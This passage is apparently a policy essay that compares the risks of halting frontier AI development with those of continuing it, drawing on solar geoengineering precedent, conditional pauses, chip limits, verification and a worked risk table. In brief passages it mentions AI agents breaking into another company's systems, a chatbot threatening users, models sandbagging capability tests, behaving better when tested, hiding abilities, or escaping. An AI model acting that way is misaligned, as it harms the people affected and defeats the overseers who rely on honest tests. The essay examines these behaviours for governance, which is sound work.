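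Solar geoengineering would be easy to stop but dangerous to stop suddenly. Reflective particles stay in the upper atmosphere for only a year or two, so governments could end the cooling at any time. But if they stopped suddenly after decades of heavy use, the warming they had held back would return quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock. A compute overhang would create a similar problem at the end of a long halt.

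Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. That is direct evidence for the early steps of a loss of control, in which AI systems break rules to reach a goal, but not for the later steps that would end in extinction. The evidence for a war over a halt also covers only the early steps. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, so states do sometimes attack technology they fear. Neither attack led to a wider war, but Iraq and Syria were not nuclear powers.

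Casper and colleagues warn that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Companies also choose what to disclose, so a lack of evidence about AI dangers may partly reflect what they keep to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

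The same bias can distort the case against a halt. Deaths from delayed medicine are easier to estimate than the chance of a lasting police state, so the smaller harm may get more attention. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, since waiting for proof can prevent anyone from collecting it. That evidence would help in assessing both sides of the comparison.

Continuing development and halting it offer different chances to learn. If development continues, researchers can study stronger systems, which may be the only way to discover some faults, but what they learn is useful only if people survive those systems' failures. During a halt, governments can learn whether rivals comply and whether inspectors can detect cheating, and researchers have longer to study the systems they have.

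Suppose the risk of building the next generation of AI is either 1 or 30 per cent, and a two-year halt would add 1 percentage point of other risk. If research during the halt could reveal which figure was right, governments could go ahead if it was 1 per cent and keep working on safety if it was 30, and the halt would probably be worth the added risk. If the research revealed nothing and made AI no safer, the halt would add risk for no benefit. A supporter of waiting should therefore be able to name the experiments that would change the decision.

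Some conditions make both halting and continuing more dangerous. If the United States and China distrust each other, they are more likely to cut corners in a race and more likely to fight over suspected violations of a halt. If alignment is very hard, continuing is more dangerous, and a halt has to last longer, which gives it more time to do harm.

An analyst should therefore compare the two courses under the same conditions. Suppose that with good relations between the powers, the risk is 10 per cent if development continues and 6 per cent with a halt. With bad relations, it is 25 per cent if development continues and 27 per cent with a halt. The halt then lowers the risk by 4 percentage points if relations are good and raises it by 2 if they are bad. Someone who compares a halt under good relations with continued development under bad relations would credit the halt with a reduction of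 19 points, which it wouldn't achieve in either case.

### The solar geoengineering precedent

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, is the closest precedent for a risk-risk analysis of an AI halt. The most studied methods would release fine reflective particles into the stratosphere or brighten clouds over the sea. The target risk is climate change, and the countervailing risks include acid rain, ozone loss, altered rainfall, termination shock and war. Pursuing geoengineering could trigger a nuclear conflict, according to Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023). Enforcing a halt triggers one in the third scenario above.

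Felgenhauer and colleagues, including Wiener, compared a world with solar geoengineering to one without it. They considered three ways of using it from 2040. In the first, countries cut emissions deeply and use a little geoengineering to keep peak warming at 1.5°C. In the second, they cut emissions moderately and use enough geoengineering to halve the warming that would otherwise occur. In the third, they hardly cut emissions and need more and more geoengineering to hold the temperature down.

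The group had no reliable probabilities for the side effects, so it placed each effect on a chart of likelihood against severity. Bars showed how uncertain each position was, and the group called the positions "speculative estimates". Arrows showed how the risks might change with heavier use. For example, a war might become more likely but not necessarily worse, while a sudden stop would do more damage without becoming more likely. Changes in regional rainfall, especially in the Asian monsoon, were among the greatest concerns because they seemed fairly likely and potentially disastrous.

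The group could draw one conclusion without knowing the size of any risk. Each increase in geoengineering probably reduces climate risk by less than the one before, while most side effects grow, so the amount that minimises total risk must be smaller than the amount that minimises climate risk alone. How much smaller depends on how fast the side effects grow, which nobody knows. The group said only that a low to intermediate amount might be best.

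It also left open whether the prospect of geoengineering would weaken countries' efforts to cut emissions or frighten them into cutting more. To compare different kinds of harm, the group suggested using the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include hunger, health and peace. It preferred them to a single measure of welfare, which depends on disputed assumptions about inequality and the discount rate. But someone still has to decide how much progress on one goal is worth a setback on another.

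*Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), by six of the same seven authors, sets out four steps: specify the action, list its possible benefits and harms, estimate the risks and the uncertainty of those estimates, and compare the results with those of other actions. The paper makes initial estimates for one specified use of stratospheric particles and recommends an international assessment to go further.

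Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues interviewed 125 experts in 21 countries about the risks of 20 kinds of climate geoengineering, half of which would remove greenhouse gases rather than reflect sunlight. Sovacool concluded that the options "merely shift risk or redistribute it", according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Weighs the Risks of Climate Geoengineering* (2022). Interviews can show which risks experts worry about and who might bear them, but they can't supply missing probabilities.

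Duncan McLaren's *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* strongly criticizes the 2022 analysis, objecting that it gave about ten pages to physical effects and only three to social and political ones. McLaren also thinks it assumed that geoengineering would be managed well without assuming the same of climate change. Comparing a well-run AI halt with a reckless race would be the same mistake. None of the three scenarios in the 2022 analysis had geoengineering doing more harm than good. McLaren points out that a worst-case rule might reject geoengineering outright because of termination shock. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties*, likewise argue that assessments have to include shocks and how societies react.

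An analysis of an AI halt would have less science to draw on than one of geoengineering. Climate researchers can model how particles would change temperature and rainfall, even if they can't predict a war, but nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligent system would behave. Geoengineering would also introduce an untried technology, whereas a halt would keep one out, though it would need untried institutions to do so. Arguments for caution about new technology therefore count against geoengineering but in favour of a halt.

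The group's conclusion about the best amount of geoengineering may not apply to a halt either. If each further restriction reduced AI risk by less than the last, while the side effects kept growing, a moderate halt would be safer than the strictest one. But a halt that binds only careful developers could be worse than no halt, even though one that binds everyone could be much better. The benefit might then come all at once when the last major power joined, and a partial halt could be the most dangerous choice.

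## Looking for options that lower both risks

A regulator who finds that a halt would do too much harm can redesign it instead of abandoning it. Surgeons did the same with Lister's method, keeping it while they looked for antiseptics that did less damage to the patient. The aim is a risk-superior option, which lowers both the target risk and the side effects. Most changes have drawbacks, and many bring a new risk, so the analyst has to repeat the comparison for each design.

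In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent without a halt, 6 per cent if a halt held and 13 per cent if it failed. A halt also added 1 per cent for war, whether it held or failed. Suppose the regulator also limits how many chips companies can buy during the halt. That lowers the risk after a failed halt from 13 to 11 per cent, because companies have less computing power to rush with. It raises the risk if the halt holds from 6 to 6.5 per cent, because safety researchers have fewer chips too. The halt now needs only a 44 per cent chance of holding to be worthwhile, down from 57 per cent. But if that chance is above 80 per cent, the chip limit does more harm than good, because the halt is too unlikely to fail.

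### Waiting for a dangerous capability

An early halt leaves safety researchers with weaker models to study and may use up public patience. A conditional pause starts only when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and ends when the developer can show that the danger won't arise.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for this design in 2023. In one of his examples, testers would check whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. The developer would have to stop once the model could do 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability. Shah expected wide support for such a rule, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. He also thought the pause might last longer, since the evidence of danger would be clearer by then.

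*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a proposal for emergency talks between the United States and China, recommends stopping just before recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems could build more capable successors with little human help. Its author is glad that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because those years brought benefits and useful experience, but thinks the time to stop is getting close.

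A conditional pause depends on a test that companies have a reason to cheat on. They could train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records.

The test also comes after training, so a model that fails it already exists, and someone could steal it or it could escape. Shah's answer was to set the threshold low, which would mean more false alarms.

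### Putting computing power into safety research

If a halt slows safety research, the regulator can require companies to use some of the freed computing power for that research. Gan's learn-first rule requires this for a year, but someone has to check that the work is really about safety.

The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on making models more capable. If the published results looked useful, the government would raise the share to about 25 per cent. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions.

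A company that has to publish its code may not want to test safety methods on its best models. Foreign developers could also read the published results, including any discoveries that also made AI more capable. In its own modelling, the group assumes that putting 25 per cent of computing power into safety would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5 per cent directly into capability research. If companies had only 5 per cent left for that research, this side effect would double the effective amount of capability research.

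The alternative is to keep the work private and have auditors judge its purpose and estimate how much the company gains from it. This protects secrets, but it requires the difficult judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

### Limiting chips and restarting gradually

A limit on chip purchases reduces the compute overhang even if the halt collapses, because companies can't rush to use chips they never bought. But customers would have fewer chips to run existing models on, and countries outside the agreement could buy the chips that companies inside it gave up. *The scramble* leaves open whether a deal should limit chip stocks.

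Under a gradual restart, companies can buy chips freely but can't use them all for training at once. Suppose 16 times as much computing power is available at the end of a halt as at the start. If the largest permitted training run doubles every six months, developers need two years to reach the new maximum, and regulators can test each generation of models before allowing the next. The slower pace further delays the benefits of AI, gives a bigger advantage to anyone who ignores the limit, and loses the safety gain that Gan found when a lab moves quickly through the most dangerous stages.

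A gradual restart does nothing if the halt collapses, since nobody would be enforcing it. The more a government doubts that the halt will hold, therefore, the more of its effort should go into limiting chips rather than into the restart.

### Writing down how the halt ends

Clear conditions for restarting make it harder for a halt to drag on without good reason. PauseAI wants development to resume once "provably safe" AI is possible and there is broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build it. These conditions don't specify what the test is or who judges it, and, as Matthew Barnett warned, such proof may never come.

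Officials need an observable condition for ending the halt. For example, researchers might hide faults in a set of test models, and the halt could end once independent auditors found 95 per cent of the faults. This test could mislead, because planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training.

An expiry date is another safeguard. An article in Lawfare points out that a sunset clause reverses the burden of proof, because the rule ends unless its supporters show evidence for renewing it. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation adds that such clauses protect against a regulator's overconfidence. But political deadlock could let an AI halt expire while the danger remained. Legislators could reduce this risk by having a pacing rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, replace the halt when it expires. The pacing rule would need its own expiry date,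 or it could become permanent.

Someone also has to decide whether the conditions are met. *The scramble* warns that people who benefit from restarting, or from never restarting, could capture that decision. AI companies would gain from restarting, while officials whose jobs depended on the halt would gain from prolonging it. One remedy is to have independent experts make the technical judgement and elected officials make the final decision, with a deadline and published reasons. This would take longer, and the experts and officials might disagree.

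### Exempting medicine and defence

An exemption for medical AI would reduce the deaths from delayed treatment, which came to about 17 million in the earlier example of a three-year halt. If exempt systems could provide 40 per cent of the lost benefit on time, the figure would fall to about 10 million.

PauseAI's proposal exempts most medical systems without having to define them. It would stop the development of general models that have more than 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers), use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or seem likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI expects nearly all narrow systems, including those for medical diagnosis, to be too small to be covered. PauseAI admits that a powerful narrow system might develop broader abilities. For example, an image generator that could draw a picture of working code would have learned something about programming.

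An exemption also gives companies an incentive to describe general research as medical. A size limit on exempt models reduces that incentive, but it excludes the large models that might help medicine most.

Defensive uses are harder to separate from dangerous ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to reporting that Winter and Bullock (2026) quote in *Radical Optionality*. Such a model can help software companies repair their products or help criminals attack them. A halt could let trusted defenders use existing models while banning the training of stronger ones. Exempting defensive training as well would risk moving frontier work into secret military projects, as Bostrom feared.

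### Checking each other's compliance

Mutual inspection makes it harder for a rival to keep going in secret and makes a government less likely to attack because of a mistaken suspicion. But formal treaties are slow. *The scramble* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. The paper proposes that the United States and China first spend two to four weeks reaching an interim deal that would give them about three more months.

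Probably only a few data centres could handle the training runs that might start recursive self-improvement, so governments could watch those sites with methods they already trust, including satellites, spies and inspectors, while they developed better ones for a lasting agreement. But inspectors might see commercial and military secrets, and leaders would have a few weeks to make decisions that they might find hard to reverse.

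Preparation would help, but *The scramble* estimates that the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff are thinking seriously about how to monitor frontier AI. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification.

False alarms need a separate procedure. If inspectors checked 200 sites a year and wrongly reported a violation at 1 per cent of them, they would make 20 false accusations in a decade, any of which could start a crisis. A second, independent check with the same error rate would cut the expected number to 0.2, but it would also give a government that really was cheating more time.

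The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This would stop a rival from gaining too large a lead, but it would let a reckless rival raise the risk for everyone.

### Rules that change with the evidence

Nobody can foresee every problem with a halt, so the rules need a way to change. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), the legal scholar Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, write that emerging technologies are hard to regulate because regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, its best and worst outcomes may be extreme, and people react to the rules.

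Rowell and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default. Regulators act on the evidence they have, keep learning while the rule is in force, and revise it at regular intervals. In an AI halt, regulators might record each month how many training runs inspectors found and what safety researchers learned, then use these records to adjust the limits once a year.

Periodic review is not enough for extreme outcomes, because the first one might leave no chance to revise the policy. Rowell and Wiener propose that regulators first specify those outcomes, then work through scenarios to help officials imagine events that have never happened. A frightening scenario can decide the policy under the worst-case rule, but in this approach it helps officials prepare.

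Rowell and Wiener call a danger "reactive" when it arises from how a technology or its operators respond to regulation. A company might split a large training run into several that each fall below a regulatory limit, or an AI system might behave better when it detects a test. Regulators can't prevent all such reactions, so Rowell and Wiener want them to also plan how to cope with those that occur. A government that banned large training runs would still need to protect its computer networks against models from secret projects.

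Regulators often fail to predict how companies will respond. Wegener (2026), in *Evidence-First Regulation*, cites a review of 13 EPA rules which found that firms complied with nearly 70 per cent of them in ways the agency had not expected. A forecast of side effects is unreliable if it assumes the wrong response, even when firms are not trying to evade the rule.

Planned revision can also be too slow. Under the EU's AI Act, officials review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses once a year and the system of governance every four years. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls both "glacial", and objects that the European Commission can choose whether to propose changes. But if a law changes too easily, companies can't plan and officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The rules for a halt should therefore specify in advance which limits can change, who can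 change them and on what evidence.

### Building capacity before deciding

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate advanced AI without yet deciding how strict the rules should be. They think AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, and that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable. They argue that governments have to start now because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

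Their recommendations include company reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences against the theft of AI models. They expect these measures to slow companies very little. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

They prefer any binding rules to have requirements triggered by specified events and definitions that an agency can update. A California bill from 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek's cheap training run had made that threshold obsolete. An agency could have changed the figure much faster than legislators could pass a new bill.

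Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium on frontier AI. They expect authoritarian states would carry on regardless, and think advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes. But a halt would need inspectors, technical experts and access to companies, and its supporters and opponents could agree to build much of that capacity.

Bullock (2026) accepts the objection that a government with new powers may start to see reasons to use them everywhere, and he can't promise that nobody would abuse them. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected officials, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which, they believe, the US Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

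The essay is less convincing about money. It claims that, given what is at stake, even a 5 per cent chance of a positive impact would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over. That reasoning would justify almost any spending, so it doesn't help a government decide what to pay for first. Preparation also removes little AI risk until officials act on it, and the essay sets no threshold for when they should.

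### When learning comes too late

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes environmental regulators as often stuck in "catch-up mode", responding to products and processes that industry has already adopted. They can still withdraw a harmful pesticide after it has injured people, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. The AI Futures Project points out that checks after the event don't work when a single failure is irreversible, so it wants assessors to estimate the risk of each period in advance.

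An adaptive rule can respond to warning signs, such as failed tests or attempted escapes, if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a score of 100 on some test marks a dangerous ability, and the best models gain 5 points a month. If testing takes one month and the government needs three more to act, the rule must trigger at a score of 80 or lower. If progress speeds up to 15 points a month, it must trigger at 40 or lower.

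A government that can act faster can set a higher trigger for a halt and so interrupt less useful work. It can save time by passing laws in advance, as an article in Harvard's JOLT Digest suggests. These laws would take effect automatically, depending on the effects of AI. For irreversible harms, however, the trigger would have to be an AI ability that appears before the harm.

The law also has to specify what happens when evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues note that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. If the law treats a missing or inconclusive test as a failed one, companies gain nothing by withholding evidence.

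These measures won't help if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between tests, or if a model hides it. Anyone who thinks either is likely has good reason to want an earlier halt. PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that, when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if they had the shortest possible time. The advice is sound when acting early does little harm, but an early halt could have large side effects, so the advice alone isn't enough to decide whether to halt early.

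### Who should do the analysis

The body that compares the risks should be responsible for both. An AI safety agency might overlook patients who die waiting for new treatments, and a health department might give too little weight to the risk of an AI catastrophe. The asbestos ban shows the danger of dividing the work, because the EPA left the safety of replacement brakes to another agency.

In the United States, OMB already reviews rules from many departments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test models but has no responsibility for medicine or war. A small central group, like the one Esty favoured, could draw on both offices. The group should not also enforce the halt, because its staff would then have an interest in finding that the halt worked.

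It might not be independent. According to a reader's comment on Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A president who can dismiss analysts can pressure them. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to pressure risk assessors too, and proposes averaging the estimates of several outside groups, using the same weights for every company. Publishing each group's estimate would make it easier to notice if one gave in to pressure.

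Wegener, who works at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, proposes that regulators separate what they can estimate now, what they can learn only by observation, and what depends on values. For an AI halt, analysts could estimate the companies' lost revenue now, but they would have to wait to see whether rivals complied. The weight that future generations deserve is a value judgement. Wegener would publish such judgements in a separate table, along with a plan for collecting evidence and scheduled reviews.

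The EPA already does something similar for air-quality standards, where it grades the evidence and has to review each standard regularly. But Wegener points out that those reviews follow a timetable instead of responding to events, and that the value judgements remain hidden in the scientific record. The reviews he proposes would not be binding, so they may be too weak for a halt that officials would need to tighten or lift quickly.

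The body should also publish its calculations and any dissenting opinions. If it must keep evidence secret, it can at least say whether that evidence changed the result.

### A template for the finding

The finding can fit on one page. This example uses the invented halt with a limit on chips and assumes a 60 per cent chance that the halt holds. The total risk is (0.6 × 6.5) + (0.4 × 11) + 1 = 9.3 per cent. Evidence grade A means measurements from similar cases, B means a credible mechanism with evidence for its main steps, and C means judgement alone. Each break-even value is the point at which the halt would stop being worthwhile if only that estimate changed. Every row counts the 10 million deaths from delayed medicine against the halt. Out of 8 billion people, these deaths equal 0.125 percentage points of risk. Adding them to the catastrophe risk raises the break-even chance of the halt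 holding from 44 to 47 per cent.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Halt specified | The US and China ban training runs above an agreed size for three years, starting when a model fails an agreed safety test. Companies may not add to their stocks of chips. Small medical systems are exempt. |
| Alternative | Development continues under existing laws and company policies |
| Overall direction of effect | Total risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9.3%, or 56 million fewer expected deaths (46 million after subtracting deaths from delayed medicine) |
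| Value judgements | Every death today counts equally; future generations are not counted |
| Next review | After 12 months, or as soon as a trigger below occurs |

| Risk or assumption | Estimate | Evidence grade | Direction of effect | Break-even value | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the halt holds | 60% | C | A higher chance favours the halt | 47% | A member gives notice that it will leave |
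| AI catastrophe if the halt holds | 6.5% | C | Lower than without a halt | 7.5% | Safety methods fail on the newest models |
| AI catastrophe if the halt fails | 11% | B | Higher than without a halt | 12.4% | Chip stocks grow, or a less careful developer takes the lead |
| War over enforcement | 1% | B | Adds risk | 1.6% | A government refuses an inspection |
| Deaths from delayed medicine | 10 million | C | Adds deaths | 56 million | Trials show that AI is saving more or fewer lives than expected |
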